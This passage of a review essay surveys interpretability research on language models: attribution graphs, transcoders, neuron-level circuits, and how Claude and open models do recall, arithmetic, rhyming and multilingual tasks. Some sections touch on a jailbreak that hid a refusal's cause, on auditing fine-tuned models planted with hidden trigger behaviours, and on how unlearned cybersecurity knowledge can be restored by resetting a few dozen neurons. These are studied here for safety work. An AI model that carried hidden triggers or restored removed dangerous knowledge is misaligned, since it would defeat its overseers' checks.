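An error term has edges going out but none coming in, so a trace that reaches one can go no further. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case where the model refuses a request, written in scrambled capital letters, for malware. Almost every node on the scrambled words is an error term, so the graph can't show what led to the refusal. The transcoder was probably trained on little text like this, though unusual prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards are among those researchers most want to explain. Larger dictionaries reduce the errors, with diminishing returns. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* reports that error terms often block the important circuits in open models as well.

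A related problem is that a graph normally includes only active features, but a model may give an answer because something suppressed a feature that would have prevented that answer. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing prompts about a famous person with prompts about an invented one. This method works only if the researcher already has an idea of what to compare.

### Matching the output by other means

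A transcoder could predict every MLP output correctly on ordinary text and still compute those outputs differently from the MLP. The difference would show only on unusual inputs or when someone changed the activations.

Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original research model. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, and the gap grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed MLP outputs better but were slightly worse at matching the direction of the response and much worse at matching its size, so accurate reconstruction does not guarantee the right mechanism.

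The graphs did better over shorter distances. On 20 prompts, the researchers removed each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph predicted, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. The experiments in their case studies also usually had the expected effects. But in those experiments, they changed whole groups of features, often at unnaturally high strengths, and used whichever range of layers had the largest effect. The results therefore support the broad outline of a circuit more than its individual edges.

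Transcoder features for addition may predict the right sum for each prompt without showing the general rule the model uses. Other researchers have evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task instead contain features that work like entries in a lookup table, each for certain combinations of digits. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" a shape in this way because training rewards them for preserving the information but not its geometry.

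One possible fix is to train the replacement model to match the original's predictions directly. The same group tried this on GPT-2, using skip transcoders. One measure of the difference between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got slightly worse, dropping from 0.723 to 0.705.

### Hours of reading for each prompt

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to read one graph. Each graph also explains only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. Researchers can calculate connections between features from the weights alone, without a prompt, but many of the strongest connections are between features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice.

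Birardi and Paulo automated the grouping of features on Gemma-2-2B. They asked a language model for a few sentences similar to the original prompt, recorded where each feature was most active in them, and applied fixed rules to name the feature and group it. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the rules sorted 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups. A human-labelled graph for the same prompt used 21 features in five groups.

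To test the groups, they suppressed those for one state and strengthened those for Texas, hoping to change the answer to Austin. This worked for 40 of the other 49 states with the automatic Texas groups and for 38 with the human ones. Both versions used automatic groups for the original state, so the comparison covers only one human-labelled graph. They then swapped answers within four kinds of question:

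| Question | Automatic groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The groups clearly capture something that influence alone does not. However, a swap counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, after a search for the best strength. The method also did much worse on painters than on state capitals, the task Birardi and Paulo had used to develop it.

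In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained per-layer transcoders on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and made a graph for each step of the model's written reasoning. They reduced each graph to statistics, such as the number of active features and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was wrong, so no one had to read the graphs. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 50%.

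| Task | Graph statistics | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| True-or-false logic | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| School maths problems | 70.2% | 62.6% |

The other methods used the model's output probabilities or its activations. On the school maths problems, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of wrong steps would also flag about 80% of the correct ones. The signs of an error differed between kinds of task. Zhao and colleagues corrected some faulty reasoning by changing single features that the analysis had identified, but they consider the method too computationally demanding for routine checks.

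## How different models do the same task

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku does various tasks. Researchers have examined at least five of these in open models too: recalling a fact in two steps, adding, rhyming, working in several languages, and recognizing an unfamiliar name. The Claude and open-model studies also differ in design. Lindsey and colleagues looked closely at a few prompts, and their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Most of the open-model studies averaged over many prompts, and several didn't use learned features at all. A mechanism found in Claude may therefore be real but not the one Claude usually uses.

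### From Dallas to Austin

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph contains two routes to this answer. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". The other goes from Dallas to "Austin" without passing through Texas, as a memorized link would.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route by suppressing parts of it. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, Claude named something that wasn't a capital.

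The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found by putting Oakland in the prompt instead of Dallas. Claude answered "Sacramento", which suggests that later layers look up the capital of whichever state the model represents. This is better evidence than suppressing the Texas features, which could spoil the answer in many ways. Swapping in places that aren't US states sometimes took a stronger intervention, so those features may fit this circuit less well.

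Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues found the same intermediate step in Gemma-2-2B, the closest match in an open model. Hanna and Ameisen note that its circuit looks similar to Claude's, although Gemma is much smaller. Birardi and Paulo's swaps in Gemma worked for most states, so the result doesn't depend on a single well-chosen prompt. Researchers have also traced a city-to-capital circuit through the neurons of a Llama model.

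Other studies suggest that the chain is less strictly sequential than it appears in the graph. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes "vertical" recall, in which successive MLP layers retrieve a fact, and "horizontal" recall, in which context built up over earlier tokens makes a fact easier to retrieve. Either can raise the probability of the other, so the model need not finish the first step before it starts the second. Claude's direct path from Dallas to "Austin" also shows that the steps can overlap.

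Researchers can check for the middle step of multi-hop reasoning without a feature dictionary. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) takes the activation at the end of a description of a person, such as Stevie Wonder, and measures how strongly it promotes the first token of the person's name. A high score shows that the model has recalled the person, but only an intervention can show that the answer depends on that recall.

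A model that answers the Dallas question correctly may still fail to combine other pairs of facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models often fail to combine facts they learned separately unless they write out the steps. Suppose a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay and, separately, that Hay was born in Showing. To say where Russ's spouse was born, it has to look up the spouse, then use the result, Hay, to look up the birthplace. The paper suggests that a representation suited to saying "Hay" may not be suited to looking up facts about Hay. Dallas, Texas and Austin probably appear together in a lot of training text, which would make the Dallas question easier.

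### Adding 36 and 59

Claude adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and that feeds into a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The answer is 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

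This method needs no separate step for carrying the 1. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the carrying method taught in schools.

The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active on some text with no written sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The volume number is the number of years since 1959, so the last digit of the publication year is the last digit of 6 plus 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, Claude predicted 1998.

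**Llama as a set of rules.** Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that Llama-3-8B does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a neuron that responds to a simple pattern and slightly raises the scores of answers that fit it. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to get most answers right. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to patterns such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180". Here is how three invented rules could pick out the answer to 36 + 59:

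| Rule | 85 | 94 | 95 | 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 90 and 99 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result is odd | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result is a multiple of 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

On problems where a rule applied, disabling the neurons for that rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems. This shows that the neurons help solve the problems their labels describe. However, the researchers defined the patterns themselves after looking at the neurons, so there could be a more orderly scheme that the labels don't capture.

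**Llama as a set of circles.** Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, represent numbers on several circles and a line, which together form a kind of helix. On a circle with period $T$, the number $n$ sits at an angle of $360° \times n/T$. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. For 36 + 59, the circles with periods 10 and 100 give

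$$216° + 324° = 540° \equiv 180°, \qquad 129.6° + 212.4° = 342°$$

The first angle stands for a last digit of 5, and the second for 95. The model still has to turn the angles into an answer. A simple way to do this is to score each candidate $m$ by how closely its angles match those of the sum:

$$\text{score}(m) = \sum_T \cos\left(\frac{360°\,(m-95)}{T}\right)$$

With six periods that researchers have found in Llama, the scores are:

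| Candidate | $T=2$ | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 3.06 |
| 75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 3.50 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The circle with period 100 barely distinguishes 95 from 96, but the circles with short periods separate them clearly. The circles with long periods distinguish 95 from 75. None of these circles distinguishes 95 from 195.

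Kantamneni and Tegmark worked out most of the details in GPT-J, an older model with ungated neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, which got 98% of the sums right, the helix for the total had less effect on the answer. They suspect Llama's gated neurons are the reason. They also couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers' angles.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP block, perform much of that step. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting the block's other neurons to zero instead left accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, one for each period, and the outputs within a group add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on the circle for that period. Setting only the two period-2 neurons to zero made Llama favour neighbouring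 answers of the wrong parity.

Llama also uses these neurons for months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February in later layers. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from this question into an ordinary sum, Llama answered 14 and sometimes 114. The circles can't distinguish those two numbers either. Even on month questions that Llama got wrong, the same test often recovered the correct sum, so Llama seems to have made the mistake when converting the sum to a month.

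### Whether the accounts conflict

The rules and the circles can describe the same neuron. For example, a neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 5 follows a rule, and its activity also repeats with a period of 10. A rule about the size of the answer serves roughly the same purpose as a circle with a long period.

The two accounts differ on how the neurons are organized. Nikankin and colleagues describe a collection of unrelated rules, while Feucht and colleagues found groups of neurons that work together and serve several tasks. For sums of numbers up to 100, Feucht and colleagues' account has better support, because it explains how the groups combine and correctly predicts what happens when one is missing. Nikankin and colleagues studied all four operations with numbers up to 1,000 and found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that one, so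 a looser collection of rules may play a larger part there.

A third account, in which models add digit by digit, is harder to reconcile with the circles. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, with carries probably handled by another mechanism. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which examines LLaMA-3-8B layer by layer, also cites evidence of column-by-column addition and carrying in other Llama models. Adding angles doesn't require a carry, so at least some models may use more than one method.

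Claude and Llama split addition into similar parts. Claude's path for the rough size plays the same role as Llama's long periods, and its path for the last digit corresponds to Llama's circle with period 10. Both models also use their addition features or neurons in text that doesn't look like a sum.

The individual parts match less closely. Claude has features for particular pairs of digits, such as 6 and 9. One of Llama's neurons does something similar in questions about hours. Its gate responds to starting times that are multiples of 5, and its other input responds to intervals that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Since the neuron multiplies its two inputs, it responds most to that combination. But for ordinary sums, the resemblance is weaker because in all 28 neurons, each input responds to both numbers.

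Some of the difference could come from Claude's transcoder, since transcoders can break a smooth shape into many separate features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) looked for Llama's addition neurons in three open transcoders. Most of the features that wrote to the relevant part of the activation each matched one of these neurons. Removing these features' contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. A transcoder can therefore preserve Llama's mechanism fairly well. But Claude's transcoder was cross-layer, and nobody has published a comparison with Claude's own neurons.

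### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Claude's second line ended in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made Claude end with "habit" more often and change the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, the researchers added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and 70% of the new lines ended in the added word.

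"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for a planned word in only about half of the poems it examines. Claude may not always plan, or the feature dictionary may lack features for some of the planned words.

Hanna and Ameisen turned this kind of experiment into a test with two conditions. In *forward planning*, an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept later. In *backward planning*, the same representation also changes the words before it, so that they lead up to the planned word. The second condition excludes cases like "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" by the time it reaches "Texas", but it can write "is" without that representation.

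They first tried sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model needs to have "accountant" in mind to choose "an" over "a". They then tested rhyming couplets. Performance on both depended on the size of the Qwen-3 model:

| Parameters | Choosing "an" where needed | Completing couplets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Always chose "a" | Rhymed less often than larger models |
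| 4 and 8 billion | Improved with size | Steering could change the rhyme at 8 billion |
| 14 billion | Correct over 80% of the time | About 60% rhymed; steering produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time |

In the test of choosing between "a" and "an", setting the features for the planned word to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", strengthening these features fivefold helped correct the error, even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The smaller models therefore had part of the mechanism but didn't use it reliably.

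In the couplets, the models showed forward planning but little backward planning. After steering a model towards a new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word of its line and had the model choose that word again, still under steering. It found the new rhyme no more often than with the original line. The graphs suggest that Qwen writes most of the line first, then attends back to the previous line for the sound it needs. Larger models did seem to plan short phrases such as "in the night".

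In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found signs of backward planning in all 23 open models they tested, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model toward a new rhyme, they averaged its activations over 85 lines with that rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token. The steered models usually produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering. The exceptions were the base versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 1B, which were weak at rhyming.

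To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then asked the model to supply the missing word without steering. Every model chose the original rhyme more often than chance. When the second line had been written under steering, the models chose the new rhyme about as often as they chose the original rhyme for ordinary lines.

The two studies probably got different results because they tested the finished lines differently. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model when it chose the last word, so the steering could produce the rhyme even if the line didn't lead up to it. Maar and colleagues removed that influence, which makes their test better at detecting a weak effect. But their test can also give a positive result when only the last few words lead up to the rhyme. The results are compatible if open models choose a rhyme early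 but shape only part of the line around it.

The models also differ in where the plan appears and what it contains. Claude's plan appeared at the line break. Maar and colleagues could steer every open model they tested at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Claude had features for whole words, whereas Qwen had separate features for a rhyme's vowel and final consonant. Anthropic has since found rhyme planning in Claude Opus 4.6 with a method that describes activations in natural language.

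### Sharing features between languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs.

The researchers then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. Claude gave a synonym in each language, although this took six times the features' usual strength. Replacing the features for the language of the prompt changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. English still had a special role, because the shared features for "large" often promoted English words more strongly than French or Chinese ones.

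Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for grammatical representations that Llama-3-8B shares across languages. They trained simple classifiers on text in 23 languages to detect concepts such as plural number or past tense from layer 16 activations. They then found the 32 SAE features that most affected each classifier. Two languages' lists had up to about 21 features in common (a 50% overlap, measured as features in both lists divided by features in either). One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

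Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages lowered the classifiers' accuracy to 61% on average. Removing only the quarter that mattered in the most languages lowered it to 64%, so these widely shared features accounted for most of the drop. Brinkmann and colleagues also used shared features to change grammar in Llama's translations. Overlap was similar in Aya-23-8B, a model built for those 23 languages, even though Llama's training text was mostly English.

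The figures of 20 out of 27 and 50% don't show that Claude shares more features across languages than Llama, because the two studies counted different things. Lindsey and colleagues counted features within groups they had already identified as multilingual, while Brinkmann and colleagues counted the most influential features for a classifier. Text length also matters. In a September 2025 note, Anthropic reported that matching English and French passages shared more active features as they got longer. Sentences at the end of a paragraph overlapped with their translations more than those at the beginning, while unrelated sentences overlapped less. The researchers think this is because the model understands the text more fully as it reads.

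In Claude, the middle layers shared the most features between languages, and the first and last layers shared the least. Llama 3.2 1B only partly follows this pattern. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) identified 540 language-specific features among two million, mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by 9 to 15 languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers. Both models therefore become more language-specific in their later layers, which determine the output words. The difference in the early layers may come from how the studies selected features.

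### Recognizing an unfamiliar name

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognize, it apologizes and says it can't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model's "can't answer" features are on by default, because features that respond to any conversation with a user activate them. When Claude recognizes a name, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features.

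Strengthening the known-answer features made Claude name an apparently random sport for Batkin. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes made its answer sound uncertain. But activating the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, so the circuit is only part of the explanation.

The same circuit helps explain some false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. Features for known people and answers were weakly active, apparently because Claude recognized his name, and they kept Claude from declining to answer. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined.

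Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had earlier found similar features in open models, including ones for unfamiliar athletes and films. They used SAEs for base models, but these features also affected whether the chat versions refused to answer. They concluded that chat training had reused an existing ability to recognize names. Claude's behaviour fits this explanation, because without the chat format it guesses that Batkin plays pickleball. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an unfamiliar name to a refusal.

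Ferrando and colleagues also found that these features disrupt the attention heads that usually carry facts about a person or thing to the final token. Claude's attribution graphs couldn't have shown this because they hold attention fixed. The main new claim about Claude is that refusal is on by default, which the open-model results don't establish.

### Which mechanisms agree

| Task | Comparison | Main reason |
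|---|---|---|
| Two-step recall | Agreement | Changing the state changes the capital in both Claude and Gemma |
| Several languages | Agreement | Shared features affect several languages in both Claude and Llama |
| Addition | Partial agreement | Claude and Llama both combine rough size with exact remainders, but their features and neurons differ |
| Rhyming | Partial agreement | Claude and open models choose a rhyme early, but differ in where they represent it and how far ahead they shape the line |
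| Recognizing names | Partial agreement | Features for familiar and unfamiliar names affect refusals in both Claude and open models |
| Refusing by default | No fair comparison | The open-model experiments tested the effect of name features, not what activates refusal in the first place |
| Share of features common to languages | No fair comparison | The studies selected and counted features differently |

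## Reading neurons without a learned dictionary

Several studies of Llama's arithmetic examined MLP neurons directly, even though researchers had adopted dictionaries because neurons seemed too hard to read. In 2026, researchers at Transluce, Anthropic and Goodfire argued that most neurons are readable. Neurons are already part of the model, so they need no separate training and don't change with a random seed. A circuit built from neurons also has no reconstruction error. If neurons are about as easy to understand as features, researchers have much less reason to train a transcoder.

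### Circuits built from neurons

Earlier comparisons may have underrated neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that they used the output of the MLP block. In Llama-3.1-8B, each of the 4,096 numbers in this output mixes contributions from all 14,336 neurons in the layer. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' own values before this mixing.

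They tested the idea on grammar. After "The parents", Llama should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The athlete that the managers like" it should prefer "does" to "do". The researchers measured the difference between the output scores of the right and wrong verbs. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the neurons by importance. They then kept the top-ranked neurons, set all the others to their average values, and ran the model on 40 new pairs. If $m$ is the average difference in score, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

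$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron set to its average. Suppose the difference is 4 in the full model and 0 with every neuron averaged. A circuit that gives 3.8 has a faithfulness of 0.95. The researchers also did the reverse, averaging the circuit's neurons and leaving the rest alone. If the difference then falls to 0.2, the same formula gives 0.05, which means that little outside the circuit can do the job.

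The researchers ranked each neuron by the change in its value between the singular and plural sentences, multiplied by its effect on the score. Integrated gradients, the usual way to estimate that effect, took ten backward passes through the model. Their method, RelP, takes one. It freezes the attention patterns and normalization factors, as attribution graphs do, and treats each neuron's nonlinear function as a fixed multiplier. The remaining nonlinearity is the product of two factors inside each gated neuron. If the factors are 2 and 3, the neuron's value is 6, but multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 6 for each, or 12 in total. RelP halves both amounts so that they add up to 6.

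On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, neuron values gave circuits about 100 times smaller than MLP outputs did. With RelP, about 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect scores, roughly matching the features of the 32K *Llama Scope* SAEs for MLP outputs. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported this conclusion. But the diagram of a small set of neurons can still be complicated. Starting from 1,000 neurons, it took about 100,000 connections between them to pass 80% faithfulness.

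Arora and colleagues then asked the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They kept the 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. They took the neurons' labels from the database in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which covers every neuron in this model. A language model had written 20 candidate labels for each neuron, and Choi and colleagues kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activity.

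The researchers picked 23 of the 257 neurons for their especially meaningful labels. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude, including "Texas" and "say a capital". The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the neurons by their labels, and some labels fit loosely. For example, one of the two "Dallas" neurons mainly concerns Houston.

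Steering gave better evidence. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" neurons, Llama named the capitals of other states. Steering changed the top answer as expected for every group except the general "state" neurons. Across 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

*do we need sparsity afterall*, a 20-hour exploratory project on Gemma-2-2B, similarly found that most neurons were active too broadly to interpret, but the few with a large effect on the answer were often readable. This may partly explain why neuron labels barely beat random ones in EleutherAI's test on Llama. EleutherAI chose neurons by how active they were, whereas circuit tracing chooses them by their effect. Even so, Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

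### Judging a neuron by what it adds

A neuron's label usually describes the text that activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also examined the fixed vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream. Shone, who was in Anthropic's Fellows programme, and Dunlap, who works at Anthropic, read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation tends to promote later. They ran many of their tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the results to answer three common objections to using neurons for interpretability.

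One objection is that a single neuron is active on unrelated inputs. For example, a neuron in layer 28 of the Llama model is active on questions about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and on questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases its activation is negative, which reverses its output vector and promotes the word "John". Its label in Choi and colleagues' database doesn't mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once no more than about 1% of the time.

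This doesn't contradict the older findings, because Shone and Dunlap use a different standard. A neuron active on both password software and the Gospels would probably have scored badly in the blind rating by Bricken and colleagues, but by Shone and Dunlap's standard it does one thing. Their standard suits studying how a model reaches its answer. It is less useful for detecting hacking requests, since this neuron would also activate on the Gospels.

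Another objection is that models represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, so a neuron's output might change meaning between layers. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

The last objection, that models spread a fact over many neurons, turned out to be true. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article about the research, reports that removing a fact took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. But most of the neurons stood for something related to the fact. When the researchers interfered with the ones that helped the model recall that García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another Latin American writer. The remaining neurons apparently still narrowed the answer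 down, and Shone and Dunlap suggest that some of models' false answers may arise this way.

### Detecting, steering and auditing with neurons

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work on open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using their labels, the passages that activated them most and the words they promoted. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector steered the models about as well as trained methods did.

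They also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Fine-tuning seemed to reuse neurons for jobs they already had, so a change in a neuron's activity could hint at what the model had learned. To test this, the researchers collected 68 LoRA fine-tunes, 58 with a hidden behaviour and 10 without. One had learned to bring up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to work out what each model had learned, without being told anything about its training. It examined each of the 58 models three times with each set of tools, and 新智元 gives these success rates:

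| What the auditor could use | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the main direction in which fine-tuning had changed the model | 61% |
| Both of these, plus neuron readings | 75% |

The audit prompts never mentioned 2027, so the Israeli food behaviour never appeared in the outputs, yet the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. Across all the models, the steering tool added 21 points to the success rate and the neurons added 14. None of the three sets included an SAE, so the result doesn't show whether neurons or features are better for auditing. Claude Opus 5.5 also marked the answers, using a description of each model's training.

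Another test concerned unlearning, or training a model to lose dangerous knowledge. Developers usually check the result with four-option multiple-choice questions, where a score near 25%, the rate expected from guessing, looks like success. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities that 23 unlearned models gave to the full text of each answer, using 1,987 questions about cybersecurity. Fourteen of the models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

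The neurons helped show how the models kept the knowledge out of their answers. In some models, including those made with the methods that looked best on multiple-choice tests, text about cybersecurity acted as a trigger that disrupted later computation. In others, the right answer formed in the middle layers and was suppressed near the final layer. This happened partly because neurons that are active on all text had become 3 to 50 times stronger, and hundreds of times stronger with one method. In some models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons put several suppressed answers back in first place.

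Two other unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, had pushed activations in one shared direction on cybersecurity questions. Removing that direction raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. This part of the work doesn't depend on neurons, because removing a direction from the residual stream doesn't require knowing which neurons wrote it.

### Goodfire's claim that networks are already clean

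The strongest claims for neurons came from Goodfire, which had earlier trained SAEs on Llama. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from the image model Inception v1, whose last layer had almost no readable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions represented broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and didn't combine unrelated concepts.

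For language models, Cammarata gives a rough estimate from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. About 90% of poles had one main function, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related functions, and Goodfire did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, OpenAI's automated labelling project, which Cammarata started, counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

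Cammarata says openly that the figure depends on how the rater defines a job. One of the essay's examples is a neuron for the *Titanic* that is also weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. Suppose it is active on 1,000 tokens with these invented strengths:

| Subject | Tokens | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The *Titanic* | 10 | 10 |
| Other voyages | 190 | 3 |
| Steam engines | 800 | 1 |

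A rater who ignores activations below half the maximum strength sees 10 tokens and one job. A rater who takes the strongest 10% of activations sees 100 tokens, 90 of them about other voyages, and might record two related jobs. A rater who looks at every activation sees mostly text about steam engines. Raters also have to decide whether similar idioms in two languages count as one job. Cammarata examined small samples more closely and, counting only strong activations, found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

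Cammarata cares more about why different things share a neuron than about the exact percentage. If superposition is the reason, the grouping is close to arbitrary. Cammarata proposes instead that neurons grow outwards during training, a pattern the essay calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which no longer contains the string "iy". The finished neuron looks like a mixture even though each step makes sense. This idea is hard to test because, with enough steps, a rater could connect almost any two subjects. Watching a neuron grow during training is better evidence than finding a connection afterwards.

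The results in the companion paper by Tigges and colleagues support concentrating on strong activations. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which the chosen experts have a total of 4,096 neurons in each layer. For every token, they kept the 320 most strongly activated neurons in each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. If the loss was originally 2 in natural-log units, it would rise by 0.058, making the correct next token about 6% less likely on average.

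They then sorted each neuron's strong activations by circuit, that is, by which earlier parts of the model caused the activation and which later parts used it. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were polysemantic. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and then wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but the comparison passages were random text, which is usually easy to rule out. A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token where it was strongly active. Putting the simulated values into the model undid 73% of the repairable damage from deleting the neuron. The agents could also write text that activated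 neurons more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text.

These results may not extend to every kind of text. testingthewaters argues that interpretability is most needed when a model does something unexpected, and suggests testing the neurons on nonsense, system prompts, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and jailbreaks. When Anthropic traced one jailbreak, the scrambled request for malware, error terms hid the cause of the refusal. A graph of neurons would have no such gap, but the neurons' labels might not fit text so unlike the examples they were based on.

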